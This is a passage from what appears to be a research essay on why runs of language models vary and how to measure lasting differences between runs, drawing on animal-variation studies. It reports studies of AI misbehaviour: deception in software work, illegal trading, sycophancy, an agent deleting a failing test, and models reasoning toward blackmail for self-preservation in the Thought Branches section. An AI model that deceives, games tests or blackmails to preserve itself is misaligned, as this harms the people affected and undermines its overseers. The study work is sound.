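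OpenAI has also restricted sampling settings. According to a reply in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread on its forum, models that reason before answering generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from "low" to "max", but not "none". LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many companies' models, advises users to leave the temperature unset for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI rejects requests that include it.

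Moonshot AI also imposes truncation on users of its Kimi K2.6 service by fixing top-p at 0.95, and it does not let them change the temperature. An experimenter who uses the service cannot find out what the model would do if the discarded tokens were available.

Researchers may not notice that a setting had no effect. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher could request temperature 0 and record it in the results, although the model never ran at that setting. Settings can also differ between models in the same study. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) measured deception by seven models in software work, using temperature 0 where the service offered the setting and the provider's defaults elsewhere, so some of the differences between those models could come from their settings.

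Experimenters can still choose any temperature with open-weight models, but the default varies with the model and software. When La Rosa checked in July 2026, the default was 0.6 in the settings file for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 1 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reference pages. Mistral's model cards suggested 0.15.

### The spread as a chosen setting

Where a sampling setting is available, an experimenter can widen or narrow the spread of a model's runs by changing one number. Variation within a strain of mice can't be adjusted that way, though animal laboratories arguably choose their spread too, since breeders decide how inbred a strain is and laboratories decide how uniform the cages are.

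This is partly right, since the inbred crickets differed less from each other than the outbred ones. But breeding and housing give only imprecise control over variation. The inbred crickets also varied more from trial to trial, and Gärtner's standardised care did not significantly narrow his animals' range of body weight. A laboratory that chooses a strain still has to measure how much the animals differ.

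Researchers who set a temperature control token probabilities exactly, but they still have to measure its effect on behavior. The same change in temperature multiplied DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trading by ten and made almost no difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro's sycophancy. The contrast with inbreeding animals is therefore smaller than it first appears. One difference remains, which is that temperature doesn't alter the weights. An experimenter can change it between runs and then change it back, whereas further inbreeding produces different animals. When a company fixes the settings, it acts roughly like a breeder, supplying models with a spread that the laboratory has to accept.

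The size of an experimental effect can depend on a sampling setting, because the spread of outputs does. Suppose a laboratory is testing the effect of a warning in the prompt, and token A leads to cheating. Without the warning, the logits of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With the warning, they are 1, 2 and 0.

| Setting | Cheating without the warning | Cheating with the warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
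| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 75 points |
| Temperature 1 | 67% | 24% | 42 points |
| Temperature 2 | 51% | 31% | 20 points |

The weights and the warning are the same in every row. In the liver study of Wistar rats, more uniform animals would have reduced the standard error without necessarily changing the compound's average effect. Here the temperature changes both the standard error and the warning's average effect. A figure such as "the warning cut cheating by 42 points" is incomplete without the temperature.

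A wider spread also may not resemble the variation in a real population. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) examined whether models could draw values from a specified distribution, such as a uniform one. Their values did not fit the distribution at any temperature tested, up to 10, and changing top-p or top-k did not correct this.

Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, compared models with 106 people who had one minute to name words beginning with F. They prompted each model 106 times, each time giving it the age, education and word count of one participant. The people produced 476 different words between them, and the most varied model produced 226. Drawing each simulated participant from a randomly chosen model produced only 179 different words on average, because the models mostly used the same ones.

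## Variation from rounding and server load

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Some answers differed this way in the insider-trading experiment. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the differences must come from the token probabilities. These vary slightly between runs because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations.

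### Rounding and the order of addition

Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The first number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, and anything in between rounds to whichever of the two is nearer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the numbers 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 to show the consequence:

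$$(1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 \to 1 \qquad\qquad 1 + (0.0016 + 0.0027) \to 1.0078$$

On the left, each small number is lost to rounding because it is too small to change the total. On the right, the small numbers first add up to 0.0043, which is more than half the distance to 1.0078, so the total rounds up. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers, although other sums still depend on the order.

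A language model computes its logits through many layers of sums, each with thousands of terms. If the order of addition changes anywhere, the logits can change slightly.

### Why the order changes

Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at the same time. A common explanation for varying answers is that each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core is fastest. Some software does work this way. The chip maker NVIDIA offers this method as the fastest setting in one of its programming libraries and warns that repeated runs may give slightly different totals.

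*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for text generation. The forward pass, which calculates the next token's logits from the text so far, typically contains no additions whose order depends on which parallel calculation finishes first, because programmers have found fixed-order methods that are almost as fast. When Horace He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. A server that receives the same requests, grouped in the same way, will compute exactly the same logits.

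To save time, the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and each user controls only their own request. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides the work among the cores differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself, but in a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the results.

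In the three-number sum, one core on a busy server might add the numbers from left to right and get 1, while on a quiet server a second core might add the two small numbers separately, giving a total of 1.0078. He demonstrated the effect by multiplying a single row of numbers by a table, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The row's results differed when they should have been the same, even though each version of the calculation gave the same answer every time.

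The text of other users' requests generally does not affect the answer. *CoRun* (2026) reports that most of the optimized routines in the software it examined give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. But the number of requests may not be the only factor. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt 50 times at each batch size alongside randomly chosen questions, and its token probabilities varied even when the batch size stayed the same. One possible reason is that the questions had different lengths, which also affects how the software divides the work.

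Mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many specialized sub-networks, have another source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the choice of sub-networks, though not random, can depend on the other requests in the batch when the server is shared.

### How a near-tie flips

Under greedy decoding, a small change in the logits changes the output only if the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which one hardware set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two answers to the same question diverged at that word.

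Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often this can happen. They ran three small models on three types of GPU and recorded the gap between the two highest logits for each of 2.6 million tokens. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even a gap of 4 makes the top token 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, so the top token was at most 11% more likely than the runner-up. Moving a BF16 model to a different type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063.

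These figures give a rough estimate of how quickly answers diverge. If 1% of tokens have a gap below 0.1, about 0.6% have one below 0.063. A change in the gap favours the runner-up only half the time, so about 0.3% of tokens flip. For an answer of *L* tokens, the chance of at least one flip is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^L$$

This comes to 45% for 200 tokens and 95% for 1,000. Cooper and colleagues' more careful version of the calculation tended to overestimate divergence, typically by a factor of 1.5. In their tests, at least two of the three GPU types gave different greedy answers on between 31% and 100% of problems. When they repeated runs on one GPU, so that only the composition of the batches changed, 6% to 25% of pairs of answers differed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and none differed in the other two.

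### A thousand greedy answers to one prompt

He tested the combined effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. He gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave the physicist's date of birth and ended just before the birthplace. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 72 or more must have diverged from one another later.

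When He replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, which give a request the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences, because neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

The split of 992 to 8 reflects how often conditions on the server favoured one token over the other, not how much more probable the model considered it. Rounding could only have reversed the order of the two continuations if their first tokens had almost the same probability, so sampling at temperature 1 would have produced them about equally often. A misbehaviour rate measured with greedy decoding can also depend on server conditions. If a model gives 50.5% to a token that leads to cheating and 49.5% to one that does not, it might cheat in nearly all runs on one afternoon and in far fewer the next.

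Sampling is less sensitive to rounding. Fu and colleagues found that rounding changes probabilities noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This is because, in a softmax over two tokens, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. A change of 0.063 moves a probability of 0.5 by 1.6 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.06 points. Rounding may still make individual texts diverge, but it barely changes the rate of a behaviour that depends on one such choice.

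### Accuracy on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested whether these effects change test scores as well as wording. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. All runs used greedy decoding. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table shows standard deviations across the 12 set-ups for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP16 is a 16-bit format with slightly more precision than BF16.

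| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 119 tokens |

In FP32, accuracy did not vary for any of the four models. The reasoning models were probably less stable because their answers are much longer, so near-ties have more chances to occur. Yuan and colleagues allowed them up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the others.

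The largest figure, a standard deviation of 9.15 points, corresponds to fewer than three problems, because each problem on such a short test is worth 3.3 points. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although over 90% of its answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the diverging answers must therefore have been right in both versions or wrong in both, or the changes cancelled out.

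The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with small batches, but Fu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested batches of 2 to 16 on single GPUs. Using four GPUs instead of two tended to increase the variation.

Yuan and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random sampling and conclude that low precision adds variance there too, but the evidence is weaker than for greedy decoding. When they averaged 16 runs per problem on AIME'24, the model that was least stable under greedy decoding had a standard deviation in accuracy across set-ups of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was lower in BF16 (0.4) than in FP32 (0.7). They attribute this reversal to the small number of problems. Much of the spread is probably ordinary sampling noise, which would occur at any precision.

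### Inputs that the experimenter does not see

Conditions other than batch size can also change an answer without appearing in the prompt. Servers save time by storing calculations for text they have already processed and reusing them when a new request begins with the same words. This especially helps agents, which send their whole growing history to the model at every step. But the reuse changes how the software groups the remaining calculations, and probably the order of addition.

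*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by running 80 agent tasks with greedy decoding, one request at a time, so that batches could not vary. With reuse turned off, all 277,280 tokens and their probabilities were identical between repeated runs, across all ten combinations of model, number format and server software. With reuse turned on, between 9% and 78% of the tasks went differently the second time.

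What the server had processed earlier determined this seemingly random variation. For one model, the experimenters turned off an additional store of earlier conversations, and the number of tasks that changed between runs fell from 31 of 80 to 1. The remaining one was the first task, which had met an empty store in one run and a filled one in the other. In a further test, they restored the stored results to the same state before each repetition, and the answers repeated exactly. On single-step mathematics problems, reusing stored results made some answers right and others wrong, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

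Cooper and colleagues found a simpler hidden input, the current date, which the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts into the prompt. When a set of their runs went past midnight, up to 38% of problems got different answers on different GPUs, although none would have differed with a fixed date. Anyone who had not inspected the full prompt could have blamed the hardware. Commercial services hide more from their users, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that they are likely to send successive requests to different GPUs.

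### Agents at temperature 0

An agent also receives inputs from the computer it works on. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) tested coding agents on 50 web projects, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. After a failed first attempt, the agent got advice from a simulated user in one condition and only the error messages in the other. Both conditions used MiniMax M2.7 at temperature 0. Since the advice came only after a failure, first attempts should have had the same results in both conditions, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) the first attempt passed in one and failed in the other. With another model, GLM-5, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

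Yang and colleagues attribute these flips to differences in the agent's environment. A web server sometimes took longer to start, so the agent got an error message and tried something else. Commands timed out in one run and finished in the other, and lists of files came back in a different order. The models ran on commercial services, so rounding may also have contributed, but the study did not measure how much.

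The count of 113 also overstates the number of independent changes. If an agent failed a task twice, the experimenters skipped the rest of the project, so one early difference could flip many later results. The conditions were also not perfectly matched after the first failure, because advice on one task could change the code the agent took into the next. Projects with the simulated user switched off in both conditions give a cleaner comparison. On one of these, the agent completed half the tasks within two attempts in one condition and none in the other.

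### Chance by design, unseen inputs and hardware chance

People often call all of this variation "randomness", but it has three different causes.

| Cause | Examples | What makes a result repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by design | The draw of a token at temperature 1 | The same sampling seed and the same probabilities |
| Unseen inputs | Other users' requests, stored calculations, the type of GPU, the date | Restoring the same inputs |
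| Hardware chance | A particle strike that changes a stored bit, cores that race each other | Nothing the experimenter can set |

Token sampling is not strictly random, because the software uses a pseudo-random number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Fixing the seed controls only the draw. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, it cannot make a commercial service reproduce its hidden conditions or stop a web page from changing.

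Random hardware faults occur but seem to matter little here. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes faults in which a chip produces a wrong result without warning. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), brief faults often come from cosmic radiation or other particle strikes, while permanent defects may show up only at certain temperatures or voltages. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), researchers deliberately introduced single faults while models were running, and on average 21.7% of the runs crashed or gave a wrong result. That figure applies only once a fault has happened. Natural faults must be much rarer than rounding flips, since He's 1,000 batch-invariant answers, about a million tokens in total, were identical.

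The agents' slow web servers are hard to place in the table. Their timing depends partly on what else the computer is doing, which an experimenter could in principle record, and partly on physical events too small to track. So racing does affect agents, but through the programs they use rather than the model's arithmetic.

### Developmental noise and room conditions

Biologists similarly distinguish chance variation from environmental variation. In *Isolating and quantifying the role of developmental noise in generating phenotypic variation*, Kiskowski, Glimm and colleagues (2019) define developmental noise as variation that arises from chance events in cells and molecules when genes and environment are fixed. An uncontrolled room condition, such as the dry winter air in which Sweep and colleagues tested one line of crickets, is part of the environment.

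If the weights correspond to genes, and the prompt and server conditions to the environment, random token sampling is the closest match to developmental noise. It happens separately in each run, as the answer is produced, and persists when the weights, prompt and server conditions are the same. But if the seed counts as part of the environment because the experimenter can fix it, only random variation from the hardware meets the biologists' definition, and that contributes almost nothing to the differences between runs.

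Batch size, stored calculations and GPU type are like the conditions in a room of mice, because they come from outside the run and can affect many runs at once. A hundred requests sent together on a quiet night may all be processed in batches of similar size, in which case their rounding errors are not independent.

Rounding also resembles development in that a tiny difference can grow. *The transcriptional legacy of developmental stochasticity*, a study of armadillos, describes development as a period when small initial changes can have large and permanent later effects. Similarly, a token flipped by rounding changes the rest of an answer. But this similarity concerns what happens after a difference appears, and the effects of a draught in the animal room could grow in the same way as those of a chance event in a cell.

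Biologists usually cannot tell afterwards whether variation came from chance or from conditions that nobody recorded. Gärtner's third component may have included unrecorded room conditions, but he could not return an embryo to its starting state and let it develop again to find out. Restoring a server's stored calculations is the equivalent for a language model, and when experimenters did this, variation that had looked like chance disappeared.

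## Whether differences between runs last

A clonal molly that swam fast in her first week tended to swim fast in her tenth. The second premise of the argument for treating runs as animals is that runs also have lasting differences. Whatever sets run 17 apart from run 18 must persist long enough for a researcher to measure it more than once.

### Where a run could store a difference

Newborn mollies may already differ when a researcher puts them in their tanks, but two runs of a model have the same weights and prompt, so they do not differ until the software draws the first token. Their sampling seeds may differ, but the early numbers in a seed's random sequence have no useful relation to the later ones, so a seed cannot make one run consistently more likely to cheat. One run might stay on a different type of GPU from another, but the GPU is part of the run's environment, and the resulting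 differences in rounding barely change the rate of most behaviours.

The weights don't change during a run, so any lasting difference between two runs must be in the text they have already produced or received or, for agents, in the state of the computer they work on. For example, a file that an agent deletes at step 3 is still missing at step 30.

As a model processes each token, it computes lists of numbers, called key and value vectors, which the software stores for use in predicting later tokens. These stored vectors may make it seem that a run also has hidden contents. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate the scale in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of an AI system could count as a mind. To predict the next token after about 100 others, the open-weight model Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

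These vectors can represent things that the text does not yet mention. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a second line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, and it steered the line towards ending in that word.

But the model computes the vectors from the text and the weights. If the software deletes them and the same model processes the transcript again, it produces nearly identical ones, including those that represent the plan to end on "rabbit". Servers routinely recompute them when a conversation moves from one machine to another. Two runs of one model with the same text so far are therefore in the same state, apart from rounding.

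Beckmann and Butlin also tested how earlier text keeps its influence. They gave Qwen3 32B a conversation in which the model had gradually come to present itself as a conscious being. They asked it "who are you?" ten times, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored vectors for the model's own earlier turns by about 15% towards its usual assistant character, without changing the text. It called itself a "language model" all ten times. In an ordinary run nobody edits the vectors, so they only pass on the effects of the text.

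### A branching test

Researchers can stop several runs midway, save each run's text and the state of any computer it is using, and continue each one from that point many times with new random draws. Each stopped run then takes the place of a mouse, and each continuation takes the place of a test. They have to stop the runs midway because they cannot retest a run after it ends.

Let *V* be the probability that a run stopped at a certain point will go on to misbehave. If misbehaviour counts as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the variance among continuations from that point is *V*(1 − *V*). *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, uses the same quantity for the uncertainty about success that remains partway through a run. If *r* is the overall misbehaviour rate, the total variance divides into a part between starting points and an average part within them:

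$$r(1-r) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{E}[V(1-V)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{r(1-r)}$$

*R* is the repeatability that biologists use, with starting points in place of animals.

Suppose a laboratory pauses many runs of two models halfway through. Half of the first model's runs have a 90% chance of misbehaving from that point, and the other half have a 10% chance. Every run of the second model still has a 50% chance.

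| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misbehaving from each starting point | 90% or 10% | 50% |
| Overall misbehaviour rate | 50% | 50% |
| Variance between starting points | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance within starting points | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Repeatability | 0.64 | 0 |

For the first model, each starting point is 0.4 from the average of 0.5, so the variance between starting points is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. The variance within each is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Comparing a hundred complete runs of each model would not distinguish them, since each model would misbehave in about 50. The two mouse colonies posed the same problem.

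As with the mice, the laboratory has to subtract the noise left in each average. With ten continuations from each starting point, the second model's observed rates would have a variance of about 0.25/10, or 0.025. A researcher who didn't subtract this would report a repeatability of 0.1 when the true value was zero.

The result also depends on where the laboratory stops the runs. Repeatability is zero at the prompt, where all starting points are the same, and 1 at the last token, where every outcome is settled. In between, it can only stay level or rise because, as *TRACE* explains, each new turn revises the forecast of the outcome, and the squared revisions add up on average to the uncertainty that remained. The first model started with a variance of 0.25 and had 0.09 left at the halfway point, so the first half of the run reduced the variance by 0.16. A laboratory that publishes a repeatability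 for runs therefore needs to include the stopping point.

Some of this persistence is trivial. Once an agent has deleted a failing test, every continuation of its run includes that misbehavior. Giving each run a second, unrelated task with its own opportunity to cheat would be more like retesting a mouse. If runs that cheated on the first task cheated more often on the second, the difference would have outlasted the situation that produced it. In mice, such a correlation could come from genes, upbringing or chance events in the womb, but in runs that start out the same and receive independent random draws, it would have to come from the earlier text or from changes the agent had made to the computer.

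### What branching experiments have found

Experimenters have used branching mainly to find out which parts of an answer determine its ending. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took individual answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tried the likely alternatives at each token, and continued from each one many times. In one case, most continuations ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney, until about the 34th token, when a wrong answer, Mia Sara, suddenly became more likely. Some of these shifts occurred at words that obviously mattered, such as the current year in a question about the British head of state, and others at punctuation marks.

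A fork of this kind changes *V* sharply in one step, which could create lasting differences between runs. But the experiment followed the branches of one answer at a time, so it did not measure repeatability for a set of runs.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied branching to misbehaviour. They tested four models that write out their reasoning before acting, using a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair. For each model, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning. Models often restate an idea after an experimenter removes it, so the researchers also measured how many times they had to resample before the idea stopped reappearing.

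Sentences that set out a plan, such as sending the man an email about the affair, had the clearest effect on what the model eventually did. Declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect, though a reader might take them as the sign of a dangerous individual. They disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Because Macar and colleagues chose only runs that ended in blackmail, their results show which text matters but not how much runs in general differ.

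*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) measured how much of the variance in a game-playing agent's final score is accounted for by a single action. An agent playing the game Craftax generated seven continuations from the same moment, and the experimenters grouped them by their first action. For a strong agent, all seven began with the same action at 85% of decisions, and 3.1% of the variance in the final score lay between groups. For a weaker agent in the same game, the between-group share was 40.5%. These agents are not language models, and the game itself has random events, but the results suggest that the share of variance one step accounts for can depend heavily on how evenly an agent spreads its choices.

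An approach that needs less computation is to test whether a run's outcome can be predicted partway through. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to forecast whether language-model agents would succeed, and stopped a run early when the forecast's confidence was at least 90%. On one set of tasks, it stopped 45% of runs early and was right about 84% of them. On a second, it stopped 37% and was right about 90%. On a third, AgentClinic, it did little better than chance. The training data came from three models and many tasks, so the successful forecasts may partly reflect which tasks were hard or which models were weak, rather than differences between runs of the same task. Branching avoids this problem because every starting point comes from the same model and the same prompt.

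### Coding agents that split early

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the most evidence on how runs diverge. Its 60,000 runs come from three open-weight models, each attempting 500 software-repair tasks ten times with every combination of two tool sets and two temperatures.

Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the divergence but did not prevent it. For the model DeepSWE-preview, with one set of tools, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at temperature 0.6 and 32 at temperature 0.

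In one task, the agent had to change how the Paginator class works in Django, a package for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched one file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied more of the code and solved the task.

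Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that small early differences cascade into different strategies, which is plausible because an agent that has read different files has different text to work from. But the pair of runs does not establish that the 94th token decided the outcome. Both runs might still have had a 50% chance of success after that token, with the decisive difference coming later. To find out, a researcher would have to continue many times from each of the two wordings at the split. The split would matter if "Let me check" led to success in 80% of continuations and "Let me search" in 20%, but if both led to success half the time, it would not have changed the chance of success.

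### Conversations tested three times

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured the same run repeatedly but did not branch it. They told seven models to play an adult with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, using three wordings of each description, and also tested the models without a description. They ran 20 conversations for each combination, and 1,370 conversations in total were complete enough to analyse. In each conversation, the model talked for 18 turns with another language model, which acted as a neutral partner and asked simple questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire, and three language models scored its side of the conversation using a parallel version of the questionnaire.

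| Source of variance | Questionnaire | Outside ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned description | 90.83% | 80.33% |
| Conversation | 5.47% | 5.72% |
| Model | 0.43% | 3.98% |
| Wording of the description | 0.69% | 1.76% |
| Turn | 0.00% | 1.32% |
| Everything else | 2.58% | 6.88% |

Conversations could differ consistently even though they account for only about 5.5% of the variance in the questionnaire, because most of that variance comes from differences the researchers created. Similarly, if a laboratory gave half its mice a powerful sedative, the drug would account for most of the variation in how far they walked, even if the mice within each group differed consistently.

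For runs of one model under one description, the relevant figure is the conversation share divided by the sum of that share and the leftover variation. This is 5.47 / (5.47 + 2.58), or 0.68, for the questionnaire and 5.72 / (5.72 + 6.88), or 0.45, for the outside ratings. Both exceed the average of 0.37 for animal behaviour, so by this calculation conversations would be more individual than animals typically are.

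These ratios are probably too high, because the statistical analysis assumed that each wording and each model raised or lowered scores by the same amount under every description. Which wording produced the higher score actually depended on the level of symptoms described. With moderate symptoms, a wording that used numerical ratings produced an average score of 12.5 at turn 6, and a paraphrased one produced 19.5. With high symptoms, the numerical wording produced the higher score, 29.9 against 27.8. DeepSeek V3.2 also scored lower than GPT-OSS 120B with moderate symptoms and higher with high ones.

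The analysis could only count these reversals in the conversation share, because each conversation has one model and one wording. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the reversals account for more than half of that share, which would lower the questionnaire's repeatability to about 0.5 or less. The outside ratings have a further problem, because the raters scored the whole conversation so far each time. Their score at turn 18 covered text they had already scored at turns 6 and 12, so successive scores would tend to agree even if the model's behaviour had changed.

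Some differences between conversations may well last. If a model describes a missed appointment in its second turn, its later turns are likely to fit a forgetful character. What lasts also depends on the measure. Under the high-symptom description, the average questionnaire score stayed at about 28 throughout, but the outside rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0.

*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result, that language models are less stable than people. People and models took personality questionnaires several times, and the models' scores fluctuated more. This need not conflict with Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues. If each test begins a new conversation, the fluctuation is variation between runs and doesn't show whether any one run is consistent with itself.

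### An intraclass correlation for questions

Research on AI agents already includes a statistic that looks much like repeatability. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether a measurement distinguishes reliably between people.

The ICC has the same formula as repeatability, but with questions in place of subjects. It is the share of the variance that lies between questions, some of which are harder than others, rather than between attempts at the same question. Most of the agents in the study attempted each question 64 times.

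On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o with web search was correct on 6.6% of attempts and had an ICC of 0.304. GPT-5 was correct on 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher ICC to mean that its success depended more on the question and less on luck.

An ICC can be high even when runs have no lasting differences. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 10% chance in the other half, and every attempt is an independent draw. The variance between questions is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.09, so the ICC is 0.64. This equals the repeatability of the first model in the branching example, but here it comes entirely from differences in difficulty between the questions.

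The coding agents also show how much tasks can differ in difficulty. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%.

A laboratory would have to measure each run more than once to apply the ICC to runs, for example by asking the same ten questions in each of a hundred conversations. It could then see whether some conversations did consistently better than others. In the usual design, each attempt is a new run that produces a single score, so no calculation can separate the lasting part of that score from the temporary part.

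### Copied runs and transplanted text

A researcher could copy run 17 halfway through and let both copies continue. Both would keep everything that had distinguished run 17 from run 18, and would then differ only through chance and their own later text. Neither would be run 17 any more than the other. If the copies misbehave unusually often, the tendency comes from the text they share, so it is not specific to either copy.

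The researcher could also paste the saved text, token for token, into the prompt of a new run, because a half-finished run is equivalent to the same model with a longer prompt. In the branching example, the state that leads to misbehaviour 90% of the time is a text, so an experimenter could give it to as many runs as needed. Researchers cannot transfer a fast molly's swimming speed to her sisters in this way.

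Macar and colleagues did a transplant of this kind. They gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They then selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The bias persisted without the hint, as the model chose the hinted answer more often when more of the reasoning was pasted in. The increase was usually gradual.

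A different model might continue the same text differently. In the rhyming example, Beckmann and Butlin imagine handing the unfinished line to another model after the words "His hunger". The second model would receive the words but not the first model's stored vectors. It would compute its own, and might plan to end the line on "habit" instead of "rabbit". A tendency that lasted through every continuation by the first model could therefore disappear when another model took over.

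An experiment by Macar and colleagues gives this some support. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into a model's reasoning as it headed towards blackmail. Sentences from other models had little effect on the blackmail rate, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. But sentences from the same model's other runs also had little effect, so the fit with the preceding text probably matters as well as the weights. The experiment inserted only single sentences, and a whole transcript might carry over better.

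### What counts as one individual

Philosophers disagree about what the individual is when many people use copies of one model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin point out that on this view the individual survives if a service switches to another model mid-conversation. They think such a switch replaces too many internal states for one mind to continue, and prefer to identify the individual with one model running in one conversation.

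They also take seriously two views based on personas, meaning stable characters such as the helpful assistant. On the first view, a conversation contains a new individual each time the persona changes. On the second, every conversation in which a model adopts the same persona is part of a single individual, which could hold contradictory beliefs because users in different conversations might have told it different things. They reject Birch's view that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for anything to persist through it.

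The same question has practical importance in law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a penalty can deter an AI agent only if it reaches the agent that did the harm. They argue that goals are not reliably tied to one model, one running copy or one conversation, and propose that the law assign an agent's actions to new legal entities similar to companies.

The sample size can depend on what counts as an individual. Suppose a laboratory has 100 runs of the first model in the branching example, and the two halfway states are two personas. If the individual is the model, the laboratory has measured one individual 100 times. If it is the conversation, there are 100 individuals. If it is a persona that many conversations share, there are two. The branching test gives a repeatability of 0.64 in all three cases, because the result depends only on how the text so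 far affects what the model does next.

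## What a misbehaviour rate across runs says about a model

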